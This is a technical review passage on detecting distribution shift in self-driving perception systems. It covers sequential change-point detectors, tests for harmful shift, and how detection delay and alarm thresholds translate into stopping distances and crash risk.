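CODiT performs best on fog and night scenes and close to the best on snow. The β-VAE tends to score foggy scenes as more normal than clear ones, as in the study by Yang and colleagues. The delays are very short, but the threshold used also flags 5% of normal windows, which is one false alarm a second if the monitor tests a new window at every frame.

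CODiT also did better than the optical-flow detector on frozen cameras and on real videos of skidding cars. On the skidding videos, with five p-values per window, its AUROC rose from 0.85 with the weakest set of three transformations to 0.91 with all five transformations.

CODiT's guarantee applies to one window at a time. Kaur and colleagues explain that a guarantee for a sequence would need a new, independent calibration set for every window, which would be too slow for real-time use. CODiT is therefore best seen as a good score that takes the order of frames into account. A car would still need a sequential detector to accumulate that score across windows, with a threshold calibrated on whole drives.

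### Modelling the dependence in prediction errors

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* builds the dependence into its detector, DC-MMD. DC-MMD monitors the error of a network that predicts the paths of other road users, so it does not use images.

On three sets of real driving data, the errors alternate between a low mode, in routine traffic, and a high mode, in dense or confusing traffic. The study describes this with a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state switches between "low" and "high" with fixed probabilities and each state has its own distribution of errors. The probability of switching at each step is 0.15 to 0.32 on motorways and 0.50 to 0.91 in city traffic. A detector that did not account for these modes could easily wrongly flag a busy junction as a change point.

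DC-MMD uses pairs of consecutive errors, $(e_{t-1},e_t)$, which can reveal a change in how successive values are related even when each value's own distribution stays the same. Song gives the example of a series whose correlation changes while every observation keeps the same normal distribution, so the change cannot be detected from single values.

The detector divides the stream into blocks of 50 steps. For each block $k$, it computes the maximum mean discrepancy $D_k$ between the block's pairs and the pairs expected in normal driving, then updates a CUSUM:

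$$W_k=\max(0,\;W_{k-1}+D_k-\zeta).$$

The offset $\zeta$ should pull the total down in normal driving. In theory, under conditions on $\zeta$ and on the size of the change, the delay grows in proportion to the threshold $b$, and the average run length is at least $50\,e^{qb}$ steps. The theory doesn't specify the constant $q$, so engineers can't use this bound to calculate a threshold. In the experiments, $\zeta$ equals the average discrepancy of normal blocks, so the total has no drift on normal data. The run length grows exponentially only if the total drifts downward, so a slightly larger offset would be safer.

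The study created changes by shifting the recorded paths of road users by half a metre on average and one metre at most, and the average prediction error rose from 1.17 m to 2.89 m. At comparable false-alarm rates, DC-MMD's detection delays were 15% to 35% shorter than those of the strongest sequential baseline. DC-MMD's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.93 on the three datasets, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 for a CUSUM that also accounts for the two modes. When the errors had heavier tails than a bell curve, DC-MMD's delay grew by at most 18%, compared with up to 52% for an ordinary CUSUM.

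These comparisons favour DC-MMD fairly consistently, but the results are hard to convert to seconds. The study reports delays of about 17 steps at a mean time to false alarm of "about 2" or "about 1", without a unit. A delay of 17 steps is shorter than a 50-step block, so the experiments may have used a sliding window.

The monitor also cannot score a three-second forecast until the three seconds have passed, and successive forecasts cover mostly the same seconds. Han and colleagues found this overlap very damaging, and the hidden Markov model leaves it out by treating errors as independent once the mode is known. A lens that slowly mists over would trigger this detector only after the predicted paths had begun to go wrong.

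## Whether a detected change harms the driving system

A change in the images is not in itself a reason to brake. An alarm is justified only if three things are true:

1. The images have changed.
2. The learned component is less accurate on the new images.
3. The lower accuracy endangers the vehicle.

All three were true in the rainy CARLA run that ended in a collision. Most of the detectors described so far test only whether the images have changed, so engineers have to assume the other two.

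Correlated frames can trigger an alarm when nothing has changed, and a real change may leave accuracy almost intact. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, by Podkopaev and Ramdas, gives a simple example of the second case. A classifier separates two bell-shaped clouds of points whose centres are four standard deviations apart. One cloud supplies 70% of the training data but only 30% of the later data. A sequential detector would soon find this change, but because the clouds have not moved, the classifier that is most accurate on the training distribution falls only from 97.9% to 97.0% accuracy.

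Finally, lower accuracy may be harmless. If the distance estimate is off by 11 m when the obstacle is 90 m away, the car still has time to correct its braking. An estimate that is too short usually just makes the car stop early.

### Painted lines on the road

A detector can correctly report a change that doesn't lead to a crash. Cai and Koutsoukos's monitor raised an alarm in all 105 drives with lines painted on the road, but the car crashed in only 69. In the other 36, about a third, the images had changed, but either the network steered well enough despite the lines or it steered badly without hitting anything. The study doesn't report steering errors, so we can't tell which. Cai and Koutsoukos leave open whether a monitor could distinguish the two outcomes from the images alone.

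Their monitor is poorly suited to that task. Its calibration set had 127 images of normal driving, all taken at noon in clear or cloudy weather. In the attack they graph, the p-values are almost zero. Any frame that scores above all 127 calibration images gets a p-value of exactly zero, so harmless and fatal lines can get the same p-value.

The study also doesn't report how many false alarms the detector raised on normal drives with this steering network. A detector that raised an alarm on every drive would also have scored 105 out of 105. On ordinary roads, harmless novelties such as fresh roadworks probably far outnumber attacks, so the share of alarms that precede a crash would be well below two-thirds.

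### Estimating segmentation quality without labels

A monitor could try to estimate the loss of accuracy from the images. Löhdefink, Fehrling and colleagues, in *Self-Supervised Domain Mismatch Estimation for Autonomous Perception*, did this for a segmentation network. They trained an autoencoder on the same images as the network and measured how well it reproduced new ones. Their measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

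$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{mean squared pixel error}},$$

in decibels, which is higher for better copies. They then compared the histogram of PSNR values on new images with the histogram on the training images. The difference is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance by which one histogram's contents must move to produce the other.

The table compares this mismatch with the network's actual loss of accuracy. Accuracy is measured as overlap with the correct regions. BDD (Berkeley DeepDrive) contains American street scenes, and KITTI, like Cityscapes, contains German ones.

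| Training images | New images | Mismatch | Loss of overlap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | Cityscapes, held out | 1.31 dB | 14.5 |
| Cityscapes | BDD, held out | 8.29 dB | 54.5 |
| Cityscapes | KITTI | 9.41 dB | 30.1 |
| BDD | BDD, held out | 0.51 dB | 4.8 |
| BDD | Cityscapes, held out | 0.74 dB | 9.9 |
| BDD | KITTI | 3.77 dB | 9.7 |

For the network trained on Cityscapes, large mismatches go with large losses in accuracy, but KITTI has the largest mismatch and a much smaller loss than BDD. For the network trained on BDD, KITTI's mismatch is five times that of Cityscapes, yet the losses are almost equal. Löhdefink and colleagues suggest an alarm threshold of twice the mismatch on held-out images, which is 1.02 dB for this network. That threshold flags KITTI but not Cityscapes, although Cityscapes reduces the network's accuracy slightly more.

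They report rank correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 between mismatch and loss. Each correlation comes from only five sets of images, including the training set, and a random ordering of five items would reach 0.6 about 12% of the time. The earth mover's distance adds very little in this experiment, since it equals the difference in average PSNR to within 0.01 dB in every case.

The method could still give a rough warning of a severe loss, but it needs a batch of images to form a histogram and would need a sequential rule before a car could use it.

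### Average error and crashes

Even a perfect estimate of average accuracy would not show whether the vehicle is in danger. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, by Hindy and colleagues, describes a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. At random times, about once in 100 steps, either the camera degraded or the aircraft moved to an unfamiliar runway. Without intervention, the aircraft crashed about 45 steps later.

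One policy replaced the camera or retrained the network only after an alarm, while the other did both every 50 steps. Scheduled maintenance had the lower mean squared error, 0.248 compared with 0.281, but averaged 3.8 crashes in 1,000 steps, while the alarm-based policy had none. A change soon after scheduled maintenance left enough time for a crash before the next maintenance. The crashes were caused by long runs of large errors, which are mostly hidden when errors are averaged over the whole period.

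The harm also depends on how the car reacts, because a prediction error that is harmless in itself can lead to a dangerous response. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues describe a car ahead that swerves slightly around debris. A network wrongly predicts that this car will change lanes, so the self-driving car brakes hard, and the vehicle behind may run into it.

### CUSUM on prediction errors

Engineers can monitor the learned component's errors directly instead of inferring its accuracy from images. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) applies CUSUM to the errors of two networks that predict the paths of nearby road users. The main signal is the average distance between predicted and actual positions over one forecast.

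Guo and colleagues altered a single point in a vehicle's recent path, within physically plausible limits, to mislead the network. They tested these synthetic changes on real paths, using 2,500 scenes from each of three datasets: ApolloScape (city streets), NGSIM (American highways) and nuScenes (Boston and Singapore). On ApolloScape, the changes raised the average error of one network, GRIP++, from 1.68 m to 4.15 m. An image monitor would be unlikely to detect such a change.

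Whether a network became less accurate also depends on the error measure. The average distance error rose in all six combinations of network and dataset, but the root-mean-square error fell in three of them. A CUSUM monitoring for a rise in root-mean-square error would probably have missed those three changes.

Guo and colleagues found that the errors before and after the change roughly follow mixtures of two bell curves. They tested versions of CUSUM that use different amounts of information about these distributions. The table gives average delays for GRIP++ on ApolloScape, with thresholds set for the same mean time to a false alarm.

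| Detector | What it knows | Delay, in errors |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Both full distributions | 3 |
| CUSUM | Full distribution before, mean and variance after | 5 |
| CUSUM | Means and variances before and after | 8 |
| Z-score | Moving average and spread of recent errors | 15 |
| Chi-square | Expected frequencies, over a window | 50 |

The paper claims 95% faster detection than "classical sequential methods", but this is roughly right only for the slowest baseline, the chi-square test, where the delay falls from 50 to 3, or by 94%. The delay is 80% shorter than the Z-score's and 47% shorter than that of the CUSUM that is given only means and variances. The Z-score is also a weak baseline for a lasting change, because the new errors soon enter the moving average and start to look normal.

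All three CUSUMs in the table need information about errors after the change, which engineers usually lack. A fourth version, the least-favourable design described earlier, assumes that the distribution keeps its shape and moves up by at least a chosen amount $\kappa$. It runs CUSUM for a shift of exactly $\kappa$. If the assumption holds, this version has the shortest possible worst-case delay in the limit of rare false alarms. In one example with a real shift of 2.5, it detected the change with $\kappa=1$ but failed with $\kappa=5$ or 10, which agrees with the earlier calculation for bell curves. The delay comparison omits this version, although it is the one a car could most plausibly use.

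### Waiting for the true path

Like DC-MMD, these detectors can't score a forecast until the period it covers has passed. At the datasets' usual sampling rates, the wait for a full forecast is about 3 seconds on ApolloScape (6 frames), 5 seconds on NGSIM (25 frames) and 6 seconds on nuScenes (12 frames).

The reported delays count errors from the first affected forecast, so they don't include the wait until each error is known. If the network makes a new forecast at every ApolloScape frame, two a second, the third affected forecast comes one second after the first, and its error is known three seconds later. A delay of "3" then means an alarm about four seconds after the first affected forecast, which is more than half the length of the braking run in CARLA.

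A monitor could score only the first step of each forecast and wait half a second instead of three, but the signal would probably be weaker. Across the experiments, the error in the final position rose by 176% on average, while the mean error over the whole path rose by 149%, which suggests that the error increases less in the early steps.

### Detecting tracking failure

An object tracker draws a box around one object in each frame, so its errors need no wait if the true box is available. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026), in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, compare the two boxes to get a quality $M_n$ between 0 and 1. Their measure of evidence is

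$$X_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_i(0.55-M_i)\big),$$

with an alarm when it reaches 10. The size of the bet, $\lambda_i$, depends only on earlier frames. If the expected quality given all earlier frames never drops below 0.55, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. This guarantee does not require independent frames, which is a real advantage over the conformal methods.

One version of the test sets its bet from the last two seconds of quality values and bets nothing while their average is above 0.55. It therefore loses no evidence while tracking is good, but it starts betting late. If quality drops suddenly from 0.9 to 0.2 at 30 frames a second, then, ignoring some smoothing, the test places no bet for the first 31 frames and raises the alarm at frame 44, after about 1.5 seconds. On the OTB-100 benchmark, the measured average delay for this version was 44 to 45 frames.

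Monroy Muñoz and colleagues tested two trackers on 50 videos from each of four benchmarks, with 50 slightly noisy repeats of each video. False alarms stayed below 10% throughout. The average delays ranged from 21 to 178 frames, but the frame rates differ, so seconds are easier to compare:

- OTB-100: 0.9 to 1.5 seconds
- TrackingNet: 1.2 to 1.9 seconds
- GOT-10k: 2.1 to 2.8 seconds
- LaSOT: 3.4 to 5.9 seconds

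LaSOT's objects tend to move more slowly, so quality declines gradually and evidence takes longer to build up.

These results rely on boxes drawn by people, which a car does not have during a drive. The alternative, using the tracker's confidence, can fail. In one video of a sheep, the tracker lost the animal but its highest match score stayed high, so the test based on that score never raised an alarm. A tracker's confidence can also be high when it is following the wrong object.

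Another confidence signal is the highest match score divided by its average over the last ten frames, and values below 0.95 count as evidence of failure. If the score falls by 1% per frame, this ratio stays at about 0.955, so no evidence of failure accumulates even though the score halves in 69 frames, or 2.3 seconds.

### Tests for harmful shift

Podkopaev and Ramdas build the distinction between harmless and harmful changes into the hypothesis itself. Engineers choose a loss, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. If $R_S$ is the average loss on the original distribution and $R_T$ the average loss on the road, the test compares

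$$H_0: R_T\le R_S+\varepsilon \qquad\text{with}\qquad H_1: R_T>R_S+\varepsilon.$$

A change that costs less accuracy than the tolerance is part of the null hypothesis, so an alarm for it counts as false.

Engineers first compute an upper confidence bound on $R_S$ from labelled normal images. During operation, the monitor updates a lower confidence bound on $R_T$ that is valid at all times simultaneously, and it raises an alarm when this lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If each bound has at most a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

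The bounds also add a margin. With 2,040 labelled images, a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality) sets the upper limit on $R_S$ 3.6 percentage points above the measured loss. Bounds that account for variance are tighter when the loss varies little, as it does for a network that rarely makes mistakes.

Engineers choose the loss, so they can make it reflect some of the danger to the vehicle. For the braking car, the loss could be 1 whenever the estimated distance exceeds the real distance by more than 2 m, and 0 otherwise. The test would then ignore underestimates, as well as overestimates of 2 m or less. The loss must be bounded, so a loss equal to the error in metres would need a cap.

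When road conditions keep changing, the test uses the running average of the loss since monitoring began, which makes late changes hard to detect. Suppose that after an hour at 20 frames a second, the share of wrong answers jumps by 50 percentage points, and the tolerance is a rise of 5 points. The running average takes another 8,000 frames, or nearly seven minutes, to exceed the tolerance, even if the test adds no margin for statistical uncertainty. Podkopaev and Ramdas address this in a familiar way, by starting a new test at every time point.

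*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) treats a harmful shift as a change point. Its detector is expected to raise an alarm sooner when the average loss rises more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses Podkopaev and Ramdas's test as its benchmark and also aims to raise correct alarms sooner.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needs true labels for some frames, though these can arrive late. Radar could supply them almost immediately for a distance estimator. For segmentation, people would have to label images after the drive, so the test would suit a fleet better than a single car. The test also assumes that observations are independent.

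### Tolerating expected shifts

*WATCH* (2025), by Prinster and colleagues, presents a method designed to adapt to mild shifts, detect harmful ones quickly and identify their cause. It uses a weighted conformal martingale, which, unlike an ordinary one, can allow for a change that engineers expect while testing for others.

The weights enter through the p-value. In the usual form of weighted conformal prediction, each calibration image $x_i$ gets a weight $w(x_i)$, which says how many times more common such images are now than they were in the calibration set. With calibration scores $a_i$ and a new score $s_n$, the p-value is

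$$p_n=\frac{w(x_n)+\sum_{i:\,a_i\ge s_n}w(x_i)}{w(x_n)+\sum_{i=1}^{m}w(x_i)}.$$

If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

For example, suppose 10% of 2,040 calibration images show dusk and the rest show daylight. On an evening drive, a new frame gets a score that 30% of the dusk images and 1% of the daylight images match or exceed. Its ordinary p-value is about 0.04, and a long run of such frames would trigger an alarm. If the weights count only dusk images, the p-value is 0.30, which is unremarkable. But that leaves only 204 calibration images, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.005.

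Weighting can't make the detector tolerate conditions that are missing from the calibration set. If no calibration image shows heavy rain, no choice of weights will make the set represent it. This limit is probably desirable in a safety monitor. However, if the monitor estimates the weights badly from the stream, the p-values will no longer be uniform on normal frames.

An expected change can still be harmful. Suppose the network makes errors on 2% of daylight frames and 12% of dusk frames. Its overall error rate is 3% on the calibration mix but 12% on an evening drive. The weighted p-values can stay uniform because dusk frames look the same as they did during calibration. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test would raise an alarm if it had enough labels and its tolerance were 5 points. Engineers should therefore check accuracy under each condition before they let a detector tolerate that condition.

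### Diagnosing the cause with two monitors

To find out which repair is needed, Hindy and colleagues run two of Luo and colleagues' recency detectors on the taxiing aircraft at the same time, one for the camera images and one for the aircraft's estimated distance and heading relative to the centreline. A failing camera should change mainly the images, while a new airport, with a wider runway, should also change the aircraft's path.

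The first experiment compared the recency detector with conformal martingales over 100 trials. For a degraded camera, the recency detector raised an alarm after an average of 14.92 iterations, compared with 38.10 for the conformal martingale. For a new runway, the averages were 21.73 and 62.80. Neither method raised a false alarm in the trials without a change.

Hindy and colleagues do not define "iteration". Each taxiing run has about 30 images, and the network uses one of them, chosen at random. Each trial stops after 200 samples, which matches the 200 altered runs. An iteration therefore seems to be one run, so 14.92 iterations would mean about 15 runs rather than 15 frames. The term may mean something else in their test on a free-floating robot, where the conformal method averages 58 iterations but they recorded only 30 runs from each starting point.

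A network estimates the distance and heading from the images, so these estimates also change when the camera degrades. This makes the diagnosis less clear than the design suggests. A later experiment added a third detector, which used image features that respond strongly to brightness. The table gives the average number of iterations before each detector raised an alarm.

| Change | Camera detector | Environment detector | Brightness detector | Correct detector first |
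|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded camera | 15.51 | 26.15 | No alarm | 100% |
| New runway | 22.72 | 16.41 | No alarm | 100% |
| Images 50% darker | 22.98 | 28.75 | 17.72 | 89% |

Both original detectors eventually raise an alarm for every kind of change, so the diagnosis depends on which one does so first. This method worked well even for the new runway, which changes the images and the path together. However, each trial had only one cause. Hindy and colleagues acknowledge that several kinds of shift can occur at once, but they did not test a degraded camera on a new runway, where the first alarm would identify at most one of the two problems.

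A wrong diagnosis can leave the system almost as inaccurate as before. The mean squared error rose from 0.17 to 0.771 on the new runway. Retraining with more weight on recent images reduced it to 0.225, but replacing the camera reduced it only to 0.759. After any repair, engineers could restart both detectors and check for another alarm, although that would take at least 13 more runs. Hindy and colleagues, like Luo and colleagues, intend their method for decisions between runs, not for emergencies during one.

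## What detection delay costs on the road

At 100 km/h, a car travels 1.4 m between frames if its camera records 20 frames a second. While the detector processes enough frames to detect a change, the car uses up road that it may need for braking.

### From the change to a safe state

Detection delay is only one part of the time $T$ between a change in the images and the moment the car is safe:

$$T=t_{\text{capture}}+t_{\text{compute}}+t_{\text{accumulate}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{act}}.$$

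The camera has to capture a frame that shows the change, and the monitor has to compute its score. The sequential detector then accumulates evidence until the evidence crosses the alarm threshold. After the alarm, the system chooses a response and carries it out by braking or handing control to the driver.

The table lists estimates of these times for the fastest detector that raised no false alarms in Cai and Koutsoukos's braking study. The 0.2 s for the decision and brake pressure to build up is an assumption.

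| Stage | Time | Distance at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next frame | 0.025 s on average | 0.7 m |
| Computing the score | 0.002 s | 0.1 m |
| Accumulating evidence | 0.66 s | 18.5 m |
| Deciding and building up brake pressure | 0.2 s | 5.6 m |
| Braking at 8 m/s² | 3.5 s | 48.2 m |

The car travels almost 25 m before it begins to slow down, and it covers three-quarters of that distance while the detector accumulates evidence. A faster processor would hardly shorten that distance here. A signal that separates normal and changed frames more clearly would help much more, because the detector would need fewer frames.

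In July 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked Tesla for a similar breakdown. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) lists four intervals:

- from when fog, glare or another obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged
- from first detection until the driver gets an alert
- from the alert until the system disengages

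The first interval includes capture, computation and accumulation. Its start is fairly easy to find in a recording when the car drives into a bank of fog, but it is ambiguous when fog thickens over several minutes or rain builds slowly.

### Stopping distance

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, judge a camera system by whether it recognises a stop sign early enough for the car to stop. They calculate the stopping distance in metres as

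$$d_{\text{stop}}=\frac{s\,t_r}{3.6}+\frac{s^2}{250f},$$

where $s$ is the speed in km/h, $t_r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction coefficient between tyres and road. The first term is the distance the car covers before braking starts, and the second is the braking distance.

At 48.29 km/h (30 mph) with a reaction time of one second, the stopping distance is 25.84 m on dry asphalt (friction coefficient $f=0.75$) and 50.72 m on wet asphalt ($f=0.25$). The reaction distance is 13.4 m in both cases, so the difference comes from braking. A coefficient of 0.25 is rather low for wet but not icy asphalt, since Vassilev and colleagues give a range of 0.1 to 0.6 for wet or icy asphalt. With $f=0.5$, the car would stop in about 32 m.

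At 100 km/h the formula gives 81 m in the dry and 188 m in the wet. In the CARLA drives, the obstacle was about 100 m ahead and the simulated rain did not affect tyre grip. On a real road with $f=0.25$, a car travelling at 100 km/h would have hit the obstacle even with a perfect distance estimate and no delay. Heavy rain can therefore be a reason to slow down even if the learned component still works well in it.

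Vassilev and colleagues cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 s, with a standard deviation of 0.54 s, for Google's and Mercedes-Benz's automated vehicles in California. If the times roughly follow a bell curve, about one reaction in six takes longer than 1.4 s. They also cite times of up to 8 s when the system disengages. In 8 s, a car at 100 km/h travels 222 m.

### Impact speed when braking starts late

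Suppose a car travels at speed $v_0$ and can brake at a constant rate $a$. It needs a distance of $v_0^2/(2a)$ to stop. Now suppose the obstacle is exactly that far away, but braking starts $d$ seconds late. The car uses up $v_0d$ metres at full speed and hits the obstacle at a speed $v$ given by

$$v^2=v_0^2-2a\left(\frac{v_0^2}{2a}-v_0d\right)=2av_0d, \qquad v=\sqrt{2av_0d}.$$

This holds for delays up to $v_0/(2a)$, or 1.74 s at 100 km/h and 8 m/s². With a longer delay, the car reaches the obstacle before it starts to brake.

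| Initial speed and braking | Distance needed | 0.05 s late (one frame) | 0.1 s late | 0.5 s late | 0.9 s late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h, 8 m/s² | 48 m | 17 km/h | 24 km/h | 54 km/h | 72 km/h |
| 50 km/h, 8 m/s² | 12 m | 12 km/h | 17 km/h | 38 km/h | 50 km/h (no braking) |
| 100 km/h, 2.4 m/s² (slippery road) | 161 m | 9 km/h | 13 km/h | 29 km/h | 39 km/h |

The first frame of delay raises the impact speed more than any later one, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres. But the impact energy, which depends on $v^2$, grows steadily with delay. In the first row, each tenth of a second adds about 6% of the car's initial kinetic energy.

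The impact speeds are lower on the slippery road only because the car in that row had 161 m to stop. With 48 m, which is enough on a dry road, it would hit the obstacle at 84 km/h even if it braked on time.

All these figures are for a worst case. If the images shift while the road ahead is empty, a delay of 0.9 s does no harm. Even with an obstacle ahead, 25 m more than the car needs to stop would make up for the whole delay. If a car has to brake at the last possible moment once in ten hours of driving, at a time unrelated to the change, the chance that this moment falls within a given 0.9 s delay is one in 40,000.

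The two events are often related, though. Smoke can come from a crash just ahead, and a low sun dazzles the driver in front as well as the camera. The true risk is therefore probably higher than calculated, but still far below one crash per late alarm.

### Losing sight of the vehicle ahead

Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated what happens when the vehicle ahead disappears from the list of detected objects. Their car's emergency-braking controller acted when the time to collision (the time until the two vehicles would meet at their current speeds) fell below 1.2 s. With normal perception, the car never collided when following another vehicle on a highway. When the vehicle ahead went missing from the list for more than 0.4 s, the car hit it in 27.3% of runs.

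Braking started 0.6 s later than normal on average, which is longer than the shortest of these detection gaps. When the other vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as newly detected. This delayed braking beyond the time lost to the missing frames, probably because the system had to estimate the vehicle's speed again.

A car can also react late to an obstacle that stays in view. When the perceived distance was 20% too long, the car braked half a second late on average. The 11 m error in the rainy CARLA run would be a 20% error at 55 m.

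These simulations used LiDAR, so their rates don't apply directly to cameras. But Ganiuly and colleagues inserted the errors after the object detector, and a camera system would send the controller the same kind of object list. The controller should respond similarly to a gap, although cameras may produce gaps of different lengths or at different times.

In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) varied the length of detection gaps and the share of detected frames. They connected a simulator to Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system, and had the car follow another vehicle to a red light at average speeds of 7, 10 or 15 m/s. The other vehicle switched at random between detected and undetected, spending an average of up to ten seconds in each state.

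As the share of frames with a detection rose to about 75%, more runs ended without a collision, but raising it beyond that made no difference. The length of the intervals without a detection mattered much more. A car that rarely detected the other vehicle could still avoid a collision if these intervals were short enough.

A car travelling at 15 m/s with a camera recording 20 frames a second moves about 1.5 m between detections if its detector misses another vehicle in every second frame. Over one minute, a detector that finds the vehicle in 95% of frames is much more dangerous if all its misses fall within one three-second interval, because the car travels 45 m in that time without detecting the vehicle.

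Even short gaps can be dangerous. In another test, a pedestrian crossed the road while the system randomly lost track of obstacles it had already detected and treated them as new. When this happened in nearly half of the frames, Apollo could not estimate the pedestrian's speed and did not brake. The system has to predict the path of someone walking towards the lane to treat them as an obstacle, whereas a vehicle straight ahead is an obstacle whatever its estimated speed. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this failure with a fatal accident in March 2018, in which an experimental automated vehicle hit a pedestrian.

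These results are a reason for engineers to report a high percentile of a monitor's detection delay, such as the 95th or 99th, as well as the average. If the vehicle has enough spare distance for a delay of one second, a delay of 0.9 s is harmless but a delay of two seconds may cause a crash, whatever the average. The CUSUM calculated earlier for a shift of one standard deviation had an average delay of 1.35 s, but about one change in ten took more than two seconds to detect.

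### Needless braking

A lower threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms, which can also lead to crashes. When Ganiuly and colleagues inserted a phantom obstacle in front of the car on the highway, the car braked hard in 41.8% of runs. It never hit anything, but in 38.7% of the hard-braking cases the headway fell below 1.2 s straight after the braking, which they regard as a significant risk of a rear-end collision.

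One proposed safeguard against phantom obstacles is to brake hard only after an obstacle has persisted for a short time. A wait of 0.3 s would have prevented 72.6% of the needless braking, because in those cases the phantom lasted less than 0.3 s. It would also have delayed braking for every real obstacle by 0.3 s, which in the worst case above means an impact at 42 km/h.

Frequent false warnings to the driver can have a less visible effect, which is that the driver may respond more slowly to a real one. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla about every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and about any effect on the share of real hazards detected. It also asks for the alarm thresholds and the counts of correct and false detections, which an outsider would need to judge the trade-off between avoiding false alarms and detecting real hazards.

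### Choosing the threshold from costs

If engineers can put costs on false alarms and delay, they can calculate the best threshold for a CUSUM. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm, $C_D$ the cost of each frame of delay, $r$ the number of changes per frame of driving, and $K$ the average evidence per frame after a change. With a threshold of $b$, false alarms occur about $e^{-b}$ times per frame and each change takes about $b/K$ frames to detect. The average cost per frame of driving is therefore

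$$J(b)=C_Fe^{-b}+rC_D\frac{b}{K}.$$

Raising $b$ reduces the first term and increases the second. The cost is lowest where the derivative is zero:

$$-C_Fe^{-b}+\frac{rC_D}{K}=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad b=\ln\frac{K\,C_F}{r\,C_D}.$$

For example, suppose the images change once in ten hours of driving, so $r=1/720{,}000$. The change raises the mean score by one standard deviation, which gives $K=0.5$. A false alarm costs as much as one second of delay, so $C_F/C_D=20$ frames. Then

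$$b=\ln(0.5\times20\times720{,}000)=\ln(7{,}200{,}000)\approx15.8.$$

The average delay is about 32 frames, or 1.6 s, with one false alarm in roughly 100 hours.

At this threshold, delay costs $b$ times as much as false alarms, or nearly 16 times. A threshold that made the two costs equal would be too low, because false alarms become exponentially rarer as the threshold rises, while the delay grows only in proportion to it.

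Nobody knows the costs precisely, but the result does not depend heavily on them. A tenfold error in any of the costs or in $r$ changes the average delay by less than a quarter of a second. If a false alarm costs 100 times as much as assumed, the best threshold rises to 20.4 and the average delay to two seconds.

Different responses to an alarm also justify different thresholds. Easing off the accelerator needlessly does far less harm than making a needless emergency stop. If it does a hundredth of the harm, its best threshold is 11.2, which the detector reaches almost half a second earlier on average. The car would then ease off needlessly about once an hour, and would make an emergency stop only if the evidence kept growing.

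The risk added by a frame of delay also varies during a drive, from almost none on an empty road to high behind a lorry. The detection threshold could therefore depend on the distance to the nearest vehicle. Radar or LiDAR would be a safer source for that distance than the camera, because the change in the images may already have corrupted a camera-based estimate.

The formula assumes that each extra frame of delay does the same harm, although the first second may do none if the car has distance to spare. It also assumes that frames are independent. With real video, engineers should replace $e^{-b}$ with the false-alarm rate they measure on whole normal drives and find the minimum numerically. If $KC_F$ is smaller than $rC_D$, the formula gives a negative threshold, which means harmful changes are so frequent or so damaging that the car should not rely on the learned component.

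### Warning time and handover

Some monitors aim to give a warning before the vehicle gets into trouble, which would leave more time to respond. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) describes one for networks that steer a car along its lane. The monitor alters the camera image in a way that should have a known effect on the steering, then runs the network on the altered image. A mirror image, for example, should reverse the steering angle. If the network steers 5 degrees left for the real image and 2 degrees right for its mirror image, the uncertainty score is 3, the difference between the sizes of the two angles. Other versions darken or blur the image slightly, which should leave the angle almost unchanged.

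The method needs one extra run of the network per alteration. It adds up the scores of the last $k$ frames, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, to avoid alarms caused by a single odd frame. As the formula is written, the sum starts with the previous frame, so the monitor responds one frame late. The alarm threshold is proportional to the highest score in the training data.

On a small physical car, MarMot identified up to 65% of external anomalies, such as fog, and all the internal ones, such as networks trained on wrongly labelled images. In a simulator, the best results were 54% for external anomalies and 88% for internal ones. Ayerdi and colleagues also report that MarMot detects internal anomalies earlier than other approaches, which matters most when there is little time to react.

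The warning a driver needs depends on whether they are watching the road. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which let the driver look away from the road at speeds of up to 130 km/h. When such a system can no longer continue, it must ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, except after a severe failure, when it may start at once.

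At 100 km/h, the car travels 18.5 m while the detector accumulates evidence. It covers 278 m in the next ten seconds and needs another 96 m to stop at 4 m/s². The detection distance is much shorter than the other two, but the learned component may be driving the car for those ten seconds, using images that the monitor has just flagged as unlike the component's training data.

The car therefore needs to reduce the danger while it waits for the driver. If it slowed gently at 2 m/s² during the ten seconds, it would travel 178 m instead of 278 m and end at 28 km/h, a speed from which it could stop in less than 8 m. A second sensor that still works could also take over keeping a safe distance. If the manufacturer treats the alarm as a severe failure, the car can begin the minimum-risk manoeuvre immediately, but false alarms would then be much more disruptive.

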